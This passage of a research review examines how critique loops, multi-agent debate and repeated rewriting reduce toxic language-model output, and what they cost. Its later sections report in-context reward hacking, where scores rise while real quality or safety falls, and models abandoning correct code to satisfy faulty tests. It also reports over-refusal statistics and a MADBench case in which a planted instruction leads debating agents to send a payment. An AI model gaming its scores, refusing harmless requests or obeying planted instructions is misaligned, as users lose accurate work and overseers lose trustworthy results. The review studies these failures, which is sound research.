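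The researchers then left out the critique and had the model revise its reply directly. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but in the largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, the critique made no noticeable difference. The paper doesn't establish why, but much of the reason is probably that the revision instruction already lists the kinds of content to remove, such as racist, dangerous or illegal material. A large model can apply that list without a critique, while a small model may need the specific problem written out first. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were also often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first replies, so it apparently didn't depend on the details of the critique. The researchers kept the critique step anyway because it may make the model's reasoning easier to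 inspect.

Written principles help a model little if it can't detect when its reply violates them. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its hidden states, then gave it 90 HarmBench prompts. Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on it became much less harmful after revision. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm but then added warnings and kept the dangerous content, which HarmBench still counts as harmful.

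The procedure used to suppress refusals may partly explain the differences. On a test of everyday moral judgement, it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, and the altered model almost always answered that nothing was wrong. Llama 3.1's accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. An unaltered Qwen2.5 might therefore have written much better critiques.

### General principles or the relevant law?

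A principle drawn at random may have little to do with the request. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model laws that fit the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. The researchers had chosen articles of the French Penal Code for each theme and translated them into English. After writing a first reply, the model received the relevant articles, explained whether its reply could lead to a violation, and rewrote it only once.

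They compared this single round with four rounds of critique from Constitutional AI, using 1,000 adversarial prompts that disguise a harmful request. Gemini 2.5 Flash had shown no weakness in manual tests with older collections of more direct requests. GPT-5 was the main judge of whether a reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful first replies | After four general rounds | After one legal round | Seconds per prompt (general) | Seconds per prompt (legal) |
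|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 | 32 |

The legal round did better for all three models and took less than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second judge, classified more replies as harmful at every stage but ranked the two methods in the same order.

The study can't show that the laws caused the improvement, because the number of rounds and the content of the critique changed together. The general version also included worked examples, which the legal version did not. The revision instructions differed too. The legal version forbade anything that might encourage harm, even in fiction, which alone could stop some replies to requests disguised as stories. To isolate the effect of the laws, researchers would need to compare one general round with one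 legal round, using the same revision instruction. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the name of the theme would work as well as the full articles.

The time saving comes from running fewer rounds, since four rounds require eight calls to the model after the first reply and one round requires two. A single general round would save a similar amount of time and, judging by Constitutional AI, might keep much of the benefit.

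The test conditions also suited the legal method. The experiment left out the roughly one-fifth of prompts in the collection that fit none of the five themes, so a relevant law was always available. It also included no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure over-refusal. The judges gave each method a score meant to account for usefulness, but in all 12 combinations of judge, model and method, this score is exactly 100% minus the share of harmful replies. It therefore adds no separate evidence about usefulness.

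### Training on the rewritten text

Running a loop for every reply is slow. Developers can avoid most of the delay by running the loop once over a large set of prompts and training a model on the results. Bai and colleagues paired each original prompt with its revised replies, discarding the critiques and first replies. They then trained a model on these pairs so that it would write something like the revised reply on its first attempt.

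The training set covered 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. People wrote about 42,500 of them, and a model generated the rest. Each prompt had four revisions, which made about 731,000 replies. The researchers mixed in ordinary helpful replies to another 135,296 prompts to keep the model from becoming less useful.

Crowdworkers who talked with the models found the model trained on revised replies less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm. It was also less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of replies against the principles and its choices became the reward for further training. This produced the least harmful model, although too much training led to harsh replies and stock reassurances.

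Newer models can produce such training data without outside feedback or written principles. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, each model first collects words and phrases that recur in its own toxic output. When one of them appears during generation, the model checks whether the sentence is toxic. If so, it rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. Each toxic sentence and its rewrite form a training pair for direct preference optimization, a training method that minimises the loss

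L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here y_w is the rewrite, y_l is the toxic original, π is the model during training and π_ref is the same model before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training responds to each pair. The loss falls when the rewrite becomes more likely relative to the toxic original than it was before training.

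After training on data from 20,000 ToxiGen prompts, the models completed 4,000 others. The share of toxic outputs fell from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 37.1% to 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. For two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, it fell from just under 40% to between 20% and 22%. At most 0.02% of the rewrites in the training data were toxic, so training reproduced only part of the reduction in toxicity that rewriting achieved.

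The same paper reports smaller reductions from training on two existing collections of toxic and rewritten sentences. The comparison isn't quite fair, since only the self-written data came from the same source as the test prompts. A comparison on Llama 3.2 3B avoids this problem because both methods used the same 6,000 prompts. One method used Perspective to help find toxic passages and a separate model to rewrite them, which reduced the toxic share from 26.8% to 14.4%. Training on the model's own rewrites reduced it to 11.4%.

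Outside feedback therefore had no advantage here, unlike in CRITIC, possibly because newer models recognise toxic text better than ChatGPT did in 2023. On labelled ToxiGen sentences, Llama 3.2 3B missed 9.5% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. The finding about feedback comes from a single comparison on one small model.

### Side effects of methods without training

Developers can also steer a model without training it or rewriting its replies. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 papers on such methods and tests a selection on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It excludes iterative rewriting methods, including RAIN, because they were much slower. Its results therefore show the side effects of the faster methods but not those of rewriting loops.

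Of the methods they tested, intention analysis is the most similar to a critique loop. The model first works out what the user wants, then answers. SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before it replies, and goal prioritisation adds a safety policy and two sample replies to the prompt. The results for Mistral 7B show large side effects. In the table, BBQ is the social bias test mentioned earlier, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

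| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | BBQ accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 9% | 86.7% | 55.6% |
| Safety instruction | 90.0% | 23% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Intention analysis | 99.0% | 36% | 50.7% | 30.1% |
| Goal prioritisation | 99.0% | 38% | 47.0% | 32.8% |
| SAGE | 100% | 100% | 61.6% | 26.1% |

All four methods in the table made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. DoLa, which chooses each token by comparing predictions from different layers of the model, lowered refusals of harmless requests to 5%, but it raised refusals of harmful ones only to about 70%, much less than the other methods did. The harmless requests come from a test whose questions are written to look dangerous, so over-refusal in ordinary use would be lower. Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which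 can misclassify a reply that expresses concern but still helps. MMLU accuracy may have fallen because the added safety prompt distracted the model from the multiple-choice format, not because the model lost knowledge.

The losses from intention analysis were smaller in Llama 3.1 70B, where BBQ accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2% and MMLU accuracy from 63.8% to 54.5%. On Llama 2 7B, the method raised the average input from 86 to 553 tokens, but the model wrote shorter answers and finished slightly sooner than without it. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations of methods on that model, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects.

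## Does discussion between several models lower toxicity?

Discussion tends to make the least safe model in a group less toxic, but it can make safer models more toxic. Unlike the loops described so far, discussion uses other models' answers as outside feedback, rather than a score or a written rule.

### How a debate works

Researchers call this method multi-agent debate and each participating model an agent. The agents can be copies of one model or different models. A simplified version of the notation in Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, a security test for such systems, gives three steps:

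1. Each agent i answers the request q without seeing the other answers. This produces ρᵢ⁽⁰⁾.
2. In each round r, every agent reads the others' latest answers and revises its own: ρᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ = Aᵢ(q, all ρⱼ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ with j ≠ i)
3. After a fixed number of rounds, either a judge scores each agent's last answer, or one more model (the orchestrator) combines the answers into one.

A typical prompt tells each agent to treat the other agents' answers as advice and write an updated answer, so the agents usually don't argue for opposing sides. The prompt doesn't mention safety, so it doesn't steer the revision toward less toxic text the way an explicit instruction would.

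### An early controlled test

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, tested the method on 100 opening messages from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from a model. They used three 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2: the base model, the safety-trained chat model, and an "uncensored" model whose further training had undone much of that safety training. They also used older OpenAI models, including text-davinci-003. They prompted each agent to be harmless, neutral or harmful.

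The agents debated for two rounds. As a baseline, single agents reviewed and revised their own answers twice. Chern and colleagues trained the classifier that produced the toxicity scores below, and it did better than Perspective on labelled conversations.

| Agent | Partner | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uncensored Llama | None | 0.621 | 0.556 | 0.527 |
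| Harmful uncensored Llama | Harmless Llama chat | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.426 |
| Harmless Llama chat | Harmful uncensored Llama | 0.279 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Base Llama | None | 0.552 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| Base Llama | Harmless Llama chat | 0.570 | 0.462 | 0.427 |
| Neutral davinci | Harmful davinci | 0.198 | 0.583 | 0.671 |
| Harmful davinci | Neutral davinci | 0.672 | 0.807 | 0.826 |

Debate clearly beat self-reflection only when a harmful agent had a harmless partner. The harmful Llama's score fell by 0.194 with a harmless partner and by 0.094 when it reflected alone, so the partner accounts for about half of the improvement. Two harmful Llamas debating each other ended at 0.519 and 0.532, about the same as one reflecting alone. The base model gained nothing from its harmless partner.

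The harmless Llama's score rose from 0.279 to 0.358, but this is weak evidence that its partner made it more toxic. The study has no baseline in which that agent reflects alone, and the agent's Perspective score hardly changed (0.078 to 0.081). The davinci result is stronger evidence. The neutral agent's score rose from 0.198 to 0.671, which made it as toxic as its harmful partner had been at the start, and the partner became more toxic too. The OpenAI results are noisy, since davinci agents with the same harmless setting started at 0.405 in one experiment and about 0.22 in another, but the neutral agent's increase is much larger than that difference.

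### Which agent gives way?

Debate seems to spread the behaviour of the more persuasive agent, which would make the choice of agents matter more than the debate itself. Chern and colleagues also ran five rounds in which one agent's answers stayed fixed and only the other agent revised. The harmful agent changed more than the harmless one, mostly in the first two rounds. However, this test used the uncensored Llama, and the davinci pair moved in the other direction.

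Even in the successful Llama debate, the harmless agent's first answer had a toxicity score of 0.279, lower than either agent's final answer. Anyone who knew which agent was harmless could have used it alone and gotten a less toxic answer with less computation.

Frequent disagreement may be a better explanation than persuasiveness. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports debates in which some agents had read false information. These agents influenced the others by disagreeing more often, which gave the others more occasions to switch, rather than by making unusually convincing arguments. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote, and on ethics questions it was worse for all three models tested. Debate did better than voting only when most of the agents were misinformed.

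The final decision can also go wrong without the other agents changing their answers. When three of five GPT-4o agents in MADBench pushed the same wrong answer, the system got wrong 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack. But in every set-up, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it, so most of the added errors probably occurred when the orchestrator combined the answers.

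Newer models did much better on this test, with 6.9% of answers spoiled for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But these models also played the dishonest agents, and may have done so less willingly or less well. The test measured wrong answers, not toxic ones, so it doesn't directly show whether a recent model would resist a toxic partner.

### Later tests on harmful requests

The most detailed later study, *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), gave HarmBench requests to two groups of three small models. In plain debate, the models read one another's replies over three rounds. In another version, GPT-4o-mini also asked them probing questions. The table shows the percentage of replies, across all rounds, that the safety classifier LlamaGuard judged unsafe. The first four columns cover the first group, and the last covers the second group (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek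 model).

| Method | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.5 | 35.7 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Revising alone | 48.5 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Plain debate | 37.2 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with a questioner | 25.7 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 28.9 |
| Revising alone with written principles | 23.3 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 15.4 | 8.3 |

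The first group's results partly match those from 2024. Plain debate helped Mistral, the least safe model, far more than revising alone did. Llama, the safest, did slightly worse in plain debate than when it revised alone. Some of Llama's and Phi's replies also went from safe to unsafe as the models responded to the other agents.

Asad and colleagues conclude that debate corrects errors that isolated models miss. Their figures consistently support this only when debate is compared with revision without guidance. On HarmBench, a single model with written principles did better than either form of debate until they added a memory of lessons from earlier failures to debate. On CoSafe, a set of less direct requests made in conversation, debate with a questioner did better than written principles even without the memory (4.5% against 8.1% in the first group).

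The improvement also appears in three larger models, all from 2025. Over three rounds of plain debate, the share of unsafe replies fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full-size DeepSeek R1. This experiment doesn't include the same models revising alone, so some of the drop may come from having a second and third attempt.

Debate with less safe models may not make a model with firm safety training less safe. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of HarmBench requests alone and 1.4% in debate, because it refused almost every time. The other two models became safer in the debate but still gave unsafe replies 30.2% and 37.0% of the time. As with the harmless Llama, using the safest model alone was the safest option.

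Other experiments disagree about whether debate helps even on average. In *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) rated the harmfulness of answers to plain harmful requests from 1 to 5. The final answers of four debate systems averaged 1.59 to 2.62, compared with 1.22 for a single agent. Those systems give agents roles such as critic or creative thinker, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the roles weaken safety training. But in MADBench, five GPT-4o agents produced harmful answers 12% less often than one agent. That test had only 100 requests, so the difference may amount to a few answers.

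### How toxicity spreads between agents

Toxic text may also influence other agents outside formal debates. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) found a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a message and the toxicity of its replies in simulated online discussions. This doesn't establish that toxic messages caused toxic replies, since a heated topic could make both more toxic.

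Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, ran the same discussion twice, changing only whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. The later agents had no instruction to be toxic, but their messages were more toxic after the hostile reply.

The effect persisted when the later agents saw a summary and the latest message instead of the full conversation. Many long-running systems use such summaries to save space. A summary can leave out the insults and still describe the discussion as a bitter conflict, which leads the next agent to write a hostile message. Wang and colleagues measure this hidden influence as

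gap(τ) = E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, neutral run]

Here tox is a toxicity score, E is the average and τ is the filter's threshold, set to 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the next message after a summary that passes the filter has an average toxicity of 0.12 in the hostile runs and 0.04 in the neutral ones (invented figures). The difference is 0.08, and the filter has missed the source of that gap. In the experiments, cleaning the text before summarising it reduced the gap considerably, while cleaning only the finished summary could leave the influence in place.

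Agents that can take actions may spread harmful decisions to each other as well as hostile language. In one MADBench case, the task was only to update an address, but a planted instruction led the agents to a bill that asked for payment. An agent working alone opened the bill and still changed only the address. When five agents debated, two at first recommended paying. After one round all five did, and the system sent the money.

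### Would a filter or separate reviewers do as well?

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine replies to each request, while a filter checks a single reply once. Stopping the debate once every agent has given a safe reply saves nearly half the calls, according to Asad and colleagues, but misses some failures that appear only in later rounds.

Their results allow a rough comparison with filtering. Each model in the second group wrote five independent answers per request, and on average all five were unsafe for 29.7% of requests. A perfect filter that picked a safe answer whenever there was one would do about as well as debate with a questioner, which left 28.9% unsafe. A filter can also return a refusal when none of the five is safe, which would eliminate the remaining unsafe answers. Real filters make mistakes, though. LlamaGuard, for example, agreed with human labels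 on 87% of 315 replies.

Asad and colleagues also tested a filter on incoming requests. After an unsafe reply, software wrote a rule describing the kind of request that had caused it, and the filter blocked later requests that matched a rule before they reached the agents. Adding these rules to debate with a questioner cut unsafe replies from 21.0% to 3.6% in the first group and from 28.9% to 0.2% in the second. The rules came from failures on the same benchmark, where many requests resemble one another, so they would probably catch fewer unfamiliar requests. The rules didn't noticeably increase refusals of harmless requests in the first group.

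The stored lessons can reduce unsafe answers even without debate at the time of answering. Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 41.5% of requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. With lessons from earlier HarmBench debates in its prompt, it gave unsafe answers to 6.5%, in a single attempt. A developer could therefore use debate to find failures, then rely on the lessons in daily use, which takes less computation than debating each request.

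Several agents can also work without influencing one another. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) had three agents rewrite a toxic sentence in different ways. Three reviewers then scored each version separately for toxicity, meaning and fluency, without knowing which agent had written it. The software discarded versions that scored too low on meaning or fluency and chose the best of the rest.

Wang used one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in every role and measured quality on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the absence of listed toxic words, overlap with a human rewrite, and fluency. One round of discussion scored 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single rewriter. Allowing up to three rounds added only 0.006, which could be due to chance.

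Most runs stopped because the text had already met the toxicity target, so this result doesn't show that a second round is useless when the first one fails. On a second set of sentences, the system averaged only 1.09 rounds. It still needed about 13 model calls per sentence because every version goes to three reviewers.

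## What is lost when text is rewritten again and again?

Rewriting can make a text less toxic by changing what it means, and the usual automatic checks often miss the change. Extra rounds add to the risk because each version builds on the last one, including its errors. Each round also takes more compute as the history grows.

### Removing the insult or the opinion

Meaning preservation is how closely a rewritten text keeps to what the original said. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, examined how it trades off against toxicity in hateful posts in English, Mandarin Chinese and Korean. Their loop has four steps:

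1. A detector trained on labelled hate speech marks the harmful phrases and grades each as milder or stronger. It also predicts which group the post attacks.
2. A language model receives the sentence with these marks and rewrites it.
3. The software scores the new version for toxicity and for similarity to the original.
4. If either score misses its threshold, the model criticises its own version and rewrites it, for up to three rounds.

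The rewriting models were small versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. The similarity score was BERTScore, which turns the words of both texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the results from 1 to 5, giving higher ratings to rewrites that kept more of the meaning and removed more of the toxicity.

| Method | Toxicity score | BERTScore | Meaning kept (Gemini) | Toxicity removed (Gemini) |
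|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting without marks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Rewriting with marked phrases | 0.35 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Marked phrases and reflection | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

Marking the harmful phrases helped the model keep the meaning, as measured by both BERTScore and Gemini's ratings. Reflection lowered BERTScore slightly but raised Gemini's rating for meaning, so this comparison doesn't settle whether reflection loses any meaning. Park and colleagues found that toxicity could keep falling from round to round, especially in Chinese and Korean, while similarity declined.

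The drop in toxicity from 0.84 to 0.35 probably overstates the effect of the marks. The detector that supplied the marks also produces part of the toxicity score, and Gemini rated the unmarked rewrites slightly better at removing toxicity. The two measures also conflict on ParaDetox, an older rewriting model. Gemini gave it a perfect 5.00 for meaning but only 1.53 for removing toxicity, which suggests that it left most of the offensive wording in place. Yet its toxicity score of 0.34 was as good as or better than the scores of four of the five AEGIS versions tested in English.

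A more basic problem is that rewriting can nearly reverse the writer's opinion. In one of the Chinese examples, the original sentence claims that disabled people are a burden to society, and the rewrite removes the toxicity by calling them a part of society. The English example keeps the criticism but softens it, turning an obscene insult into a complaint that someone is being thoughtless.

The example about disabled people, by contrast, contains no rude words to remove. The claim itself is harmful, so no rewrite can keep the claim and remove the harm. Losing the claim may not matter in a model's own draft, since a developer may want it gone. It matters a great deal when software rewrites a person's post, because readers would see an opinion the person never expressed. Withholding the post would avoid this.

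### Can software detect a reversed meaning?

Similarity scores like BERTScore are poor at detecting reversals because a reversal often changes only a word or two. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, tested this with 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec laws, such as replacing "must" with "may". The edits kept 93% of the wording on average. Baral measured each metric's response as

(score of identical pair − score of edited pair) / (score of identical pair − score of unrelated pair)

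A result near 0 means the edit barely changes the metric's score, and a result of 1 means the edit lowers the score as much as substituting an unrelated sentence would. One version of BERTScore gave identical sentences 1.000, edited ones 0.982 and unrelated ones 0.193. The edit lowered the score by 0.018 and an unrelated sentence lowered it by 0.807, so the result is 0.018 / 0.807, or about 0.02. All seven metrics of this general type had results below 0.04.

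Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, did much better, scoring 0.67 when Baral applied them in both directions. A language model acting as judge scored 0.37 with a rubric that deducted one point per error, and 0.69 with a plainer instruction. Baral acknowledges that the entailment score may overstate how well these models perform, because they train on many sentences that differ by a negation or a similar small change.

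Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in software already in use. The program was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, but it missed all 56 such changes in the test, including one from withholding a study drug to administering it. That pair had a similarity score of 0.96, and the program flagged only pairs below 0.60. A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, since none did much better than guessing. An entailment model did well on the first set of examples but was close to guessing on a separately written set. The test sets were small, so the exact rates may not carry over to other software.

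Detoxification makes the problem worse, because a faithful rewrite of an abusive sentence may need mostly new words. Frias found that reversed instructions shared far more words with the original than faithful restatements did. A similarity threshold could therefore accept the reversal in the Chinese example and reject a careful paraphrase. An entailment check might catch the reversal, but it might also reject acceptable softening, such as replacing "idiot" with "thoughtless", because being thoughtless doesn't imply being an idiot.

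*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each rewrite with a version written by a person as well as with the original. The human version gives the metric an example of acceptable rewording, but such references exist only for prepared test sets, not for new text.

Stronger models have done better in human evaluations. For *AraDetox* (2026), a collection of rewritten posts in several Arabic dialects, human raters judged that GPT and Gemini models had kept the meaning in about 86% to 93% of cases and removed the offence in 87% to 93%. Severe loss of meaning is therefore avoidable, but an error rate of 7% to 14% would be high for a system that edits people's posts automatically.

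### Small changes add up

Meaning can also shift gradually, even when no single rewrite looks wrong. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports this for repeated machine translation, where small changes of wording and fact built up until the text differed greatly from the original. A loop that compares each version only with the previous one could miss this drift. Comparing every version with the original is safer, but it still requires a measure that can detect the change.

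Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through 50 successive rewrites by the same model. When they told the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, although the instruction didn't mention toxicity. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten the texts, and GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them.

A straight line, y = a + s × x, describes the long-run tendency, where x is a property of the starting text and y is the same property after a chain of 50 rewrites. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text toward a / (1 − s). For example, with invented values of a = 0.02 and s = 0.1, a text with a toxicity score of 0.80 would score 0.10 after one chain and 0.03 after a second, approaching about 0.022. The pull toward this endpoint was stronger for toxicity than for length, reading difficulty or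 positive tone.

Some of the improvement in a detoxification loop may therefore come from the rewriting itself rather than the criticism. Researchers could test this by adding a comparison group in which the model only rephrases each draft. Perez and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may drift differently.

### Do earlier drafts help or mislead?

Self-Refine keeps all earlier drafts in the prompt so that the model won't repeat its mistakes. Experiments on reasoning suggest that this can make answers worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a wrong solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. Most of the open models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on competition mathematics than when they saw no earlier solution, an effect the researchers called contextual drag.

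The effect varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on four sets of competition problems fell from 40–59% to 13–21%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by about six percentage points on two of the sets and changed by about one point on the other two. The sets were small (10 to 21 problems), and Cheng and colleagues chose problems that some models sometimes got wrong.

Seeing a wrong solution lowered the models' accuracy on most tasks even when the researchers told them it was wrong, so failure to notice the error explains only part of the drop. On an arithmetic puzzle, the researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions the models wrote after seeing a wrong one were closer to it than solutions they wrote without seeing it, so the models had reused some of its structure.

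When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy fell over the rounds, whereas taking the most common answer from independent attempts raised accuracy. Removing the faulty steps from the earlier solution before trying again recovered some of the lost accuracy but at least doubled the compute. Training the model to start over after finding an error also helped, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

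Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, studied the effect of the instruction instead. They had four models write an answer and revise it 11 times, using either vague instructions, such as "improve it", or specific ones. (They call each version a turn, but a revision is a round in the terms used here.) The results depended on the type of task:

- **Ideas:** Most of the change came early. Asking for more practical ideas made them more feasible, while asking for novelty raised originality at first but lowered feasibility later. Llama 3.1 8B increasingly repeated itself, and its last answers were over 16 times as long as its first when it was asked for novelty.
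- **Code:** Correctness usually peaked in the first version and often fell to almost zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.
- **Mathematics:** Late revisions helped if the instruction was to explain each step in more detail. The final success rate was then 74% to 82% for three of the models, while asking for a different method usually left it below 20%.

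Each revision prompt contained the previous answer and the instruction, but not the original task. This probably explains part of the collapse in code, because a model without the specification may change something the tests require. The study therefore doesn't show that a loop that includes the task in every prompt would fail as badly.

The two studies tested reasoning, code and ideas, not toxicity, so their relevance to detoxification is an inference. Contextual drag would fit the finding that Mistral-7B often kept a toxic phrase and added mild text after it, but a vague instruction could also explain that. Starting afresh is a reasonable option when a model revises its own answer, since a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is of little use. But someone else's toxic post contains the meaning that the rewrite is supposed to keep, so starting afresh doesn't suit that task.

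### When the loop has another goal

A loop can also make text more toxic if it optimises something else. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 experiment by another team in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. Both engagement and toxicity rose. One likely reason is that provocative posts attract attention, and the loop scored only engagement, so it did not penalise toxicity.

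This is one form of in-context reward hacking, in which a model raises the score it receives while doing worse at what people want. The feedback in the model's prompt is enough to cause this, without any change to its weights.

Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the model scored each version and suggested changes. The scores and human ratings of the essays were supposed to measure the same quality. The scores rose and stayed high, but the human ratings fell in the last round. The problem was smaller with GPT-4.

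The shared history seems to have caused much of the gap. When GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier versions and comments, its ratings stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of history. A detoxification loop could likewise have its final judge read only the original and the rewrite. Pan and colleagues tested essays, though, so any benefit for detoxification is also an inference.

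Later work has found related problems in newer models, but mostly in code. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) swapped the expected results of two test cases, so correct programs received some wrong feedback. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes abandoned correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. For most models, accuracy fell most in the first revision, but Claude's kept falling. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) found that 73.8% of attempts to optimise one set of programs improved the measured score without improving performance on the real task.

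*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the later study closest to the tweet experiment. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts that would appeal to simulated readers. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly more common for both models but stayed below 2%. The experiment changed the models' weights and didn't measure toxicity, so it supports the general concern but doesn't confirm the earlier result.

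### How cost grows with rounds

The cost of a loop can grow much faster than the number of rounds if the prompt keeps the full history, as in Self-Refine. If the request has q tokens, each draft d and each comment c, the model reads

q + k × (d + c)

tokens for the revision in round k. Adding this up over n rounds gives

n × q + (d + c) × n × (n + 1) / 2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Suppose the request has 100 tokens, each draft has 200 and each comment has 100. The table includes the first draft and the comments but leaves out the fixed instructions. Each comment requires reading the request and the current draft.

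| Rounds | Tokens written | Tokens read with full history | Tokens read with only the latest draft and comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,400 | 4,700 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 20,600 | 7,100 |

Over ten rounds, a model that sees the full history reads almost 26 times as much text as it does in one round, compared with about nine times as much if it sees only the latest draft and comment. This assumes that drafts stay the same length. If they grow, as the programs in Javaji and colleagues' study did, the amount of text to read rises faster.

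Extra rounds also add time, as the *Statutory AI* timings showed. Dropping old drafts saves tokens and may reduce contextual drag, but the model still needs the original text to check whether the meaning has changed.

### When should a loop stop?

Developers can set a fixed number of rounds, stop when the text meets a threshold, or run several rounds and keep the best version. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. In it, a person has judged whether each version keeps the original meaning.

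| Version | Toxicity score | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | Yes |
| Round 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Round 2 | 0.09 | Partly |
| Round 3 | 0.14 | No |
| Round 4 | 0.05 | No |

Stopping after four rounds and choosing the version with the lowest toxicity score both give the round 4 version, which has lost the original meaning. A toxicity threshold of 0.10 stops the rewriting at round 2, and a threshold of 0.30 stops it at round 1. Choosing the least toxic version that fully preserves the meaning also gives the round 1 version.

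A fixed number of rounds makes the amount of computation predictable, but later rounds can make some texts worse, as in Krishna's experiment. Stopping after one or two rounds usually keeps most of the reduction in toxicity.

With a score threshold, rewriting continues only while the text still seems to need it. But one wrong score can end the loop too early, for example if a classifier misses a polite insult. AEGIS also requires a minimum similarity to the original, which reduces the risk of losing the meaning, but a rewrite that reverses the meaning might well still score high enough on BERTScore. The number of rounds also needs a limit, because some texts will never meet the threshold.

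Keeping the best version protects against a bad final round, but it takes as much computation as running all the rounds. It also makes the result depend more on the score used to choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a similar method, in which software picks the highest-scoring of several independent outputs. When the score is imperfect, choosing from more outputs at first raises the true quality of the chosen output and then lowers it, because that output is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high. The risk is probably small in a loop with three or four drafts, but it grows if developers generate many versions of every draft.

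Sometimes no rewrite can be both harmless and faithful to the original, as with the claim about disabled people. More rounds of rewriting can't solve this, so the software needs another option, such as withholding the text or sending it to a person.

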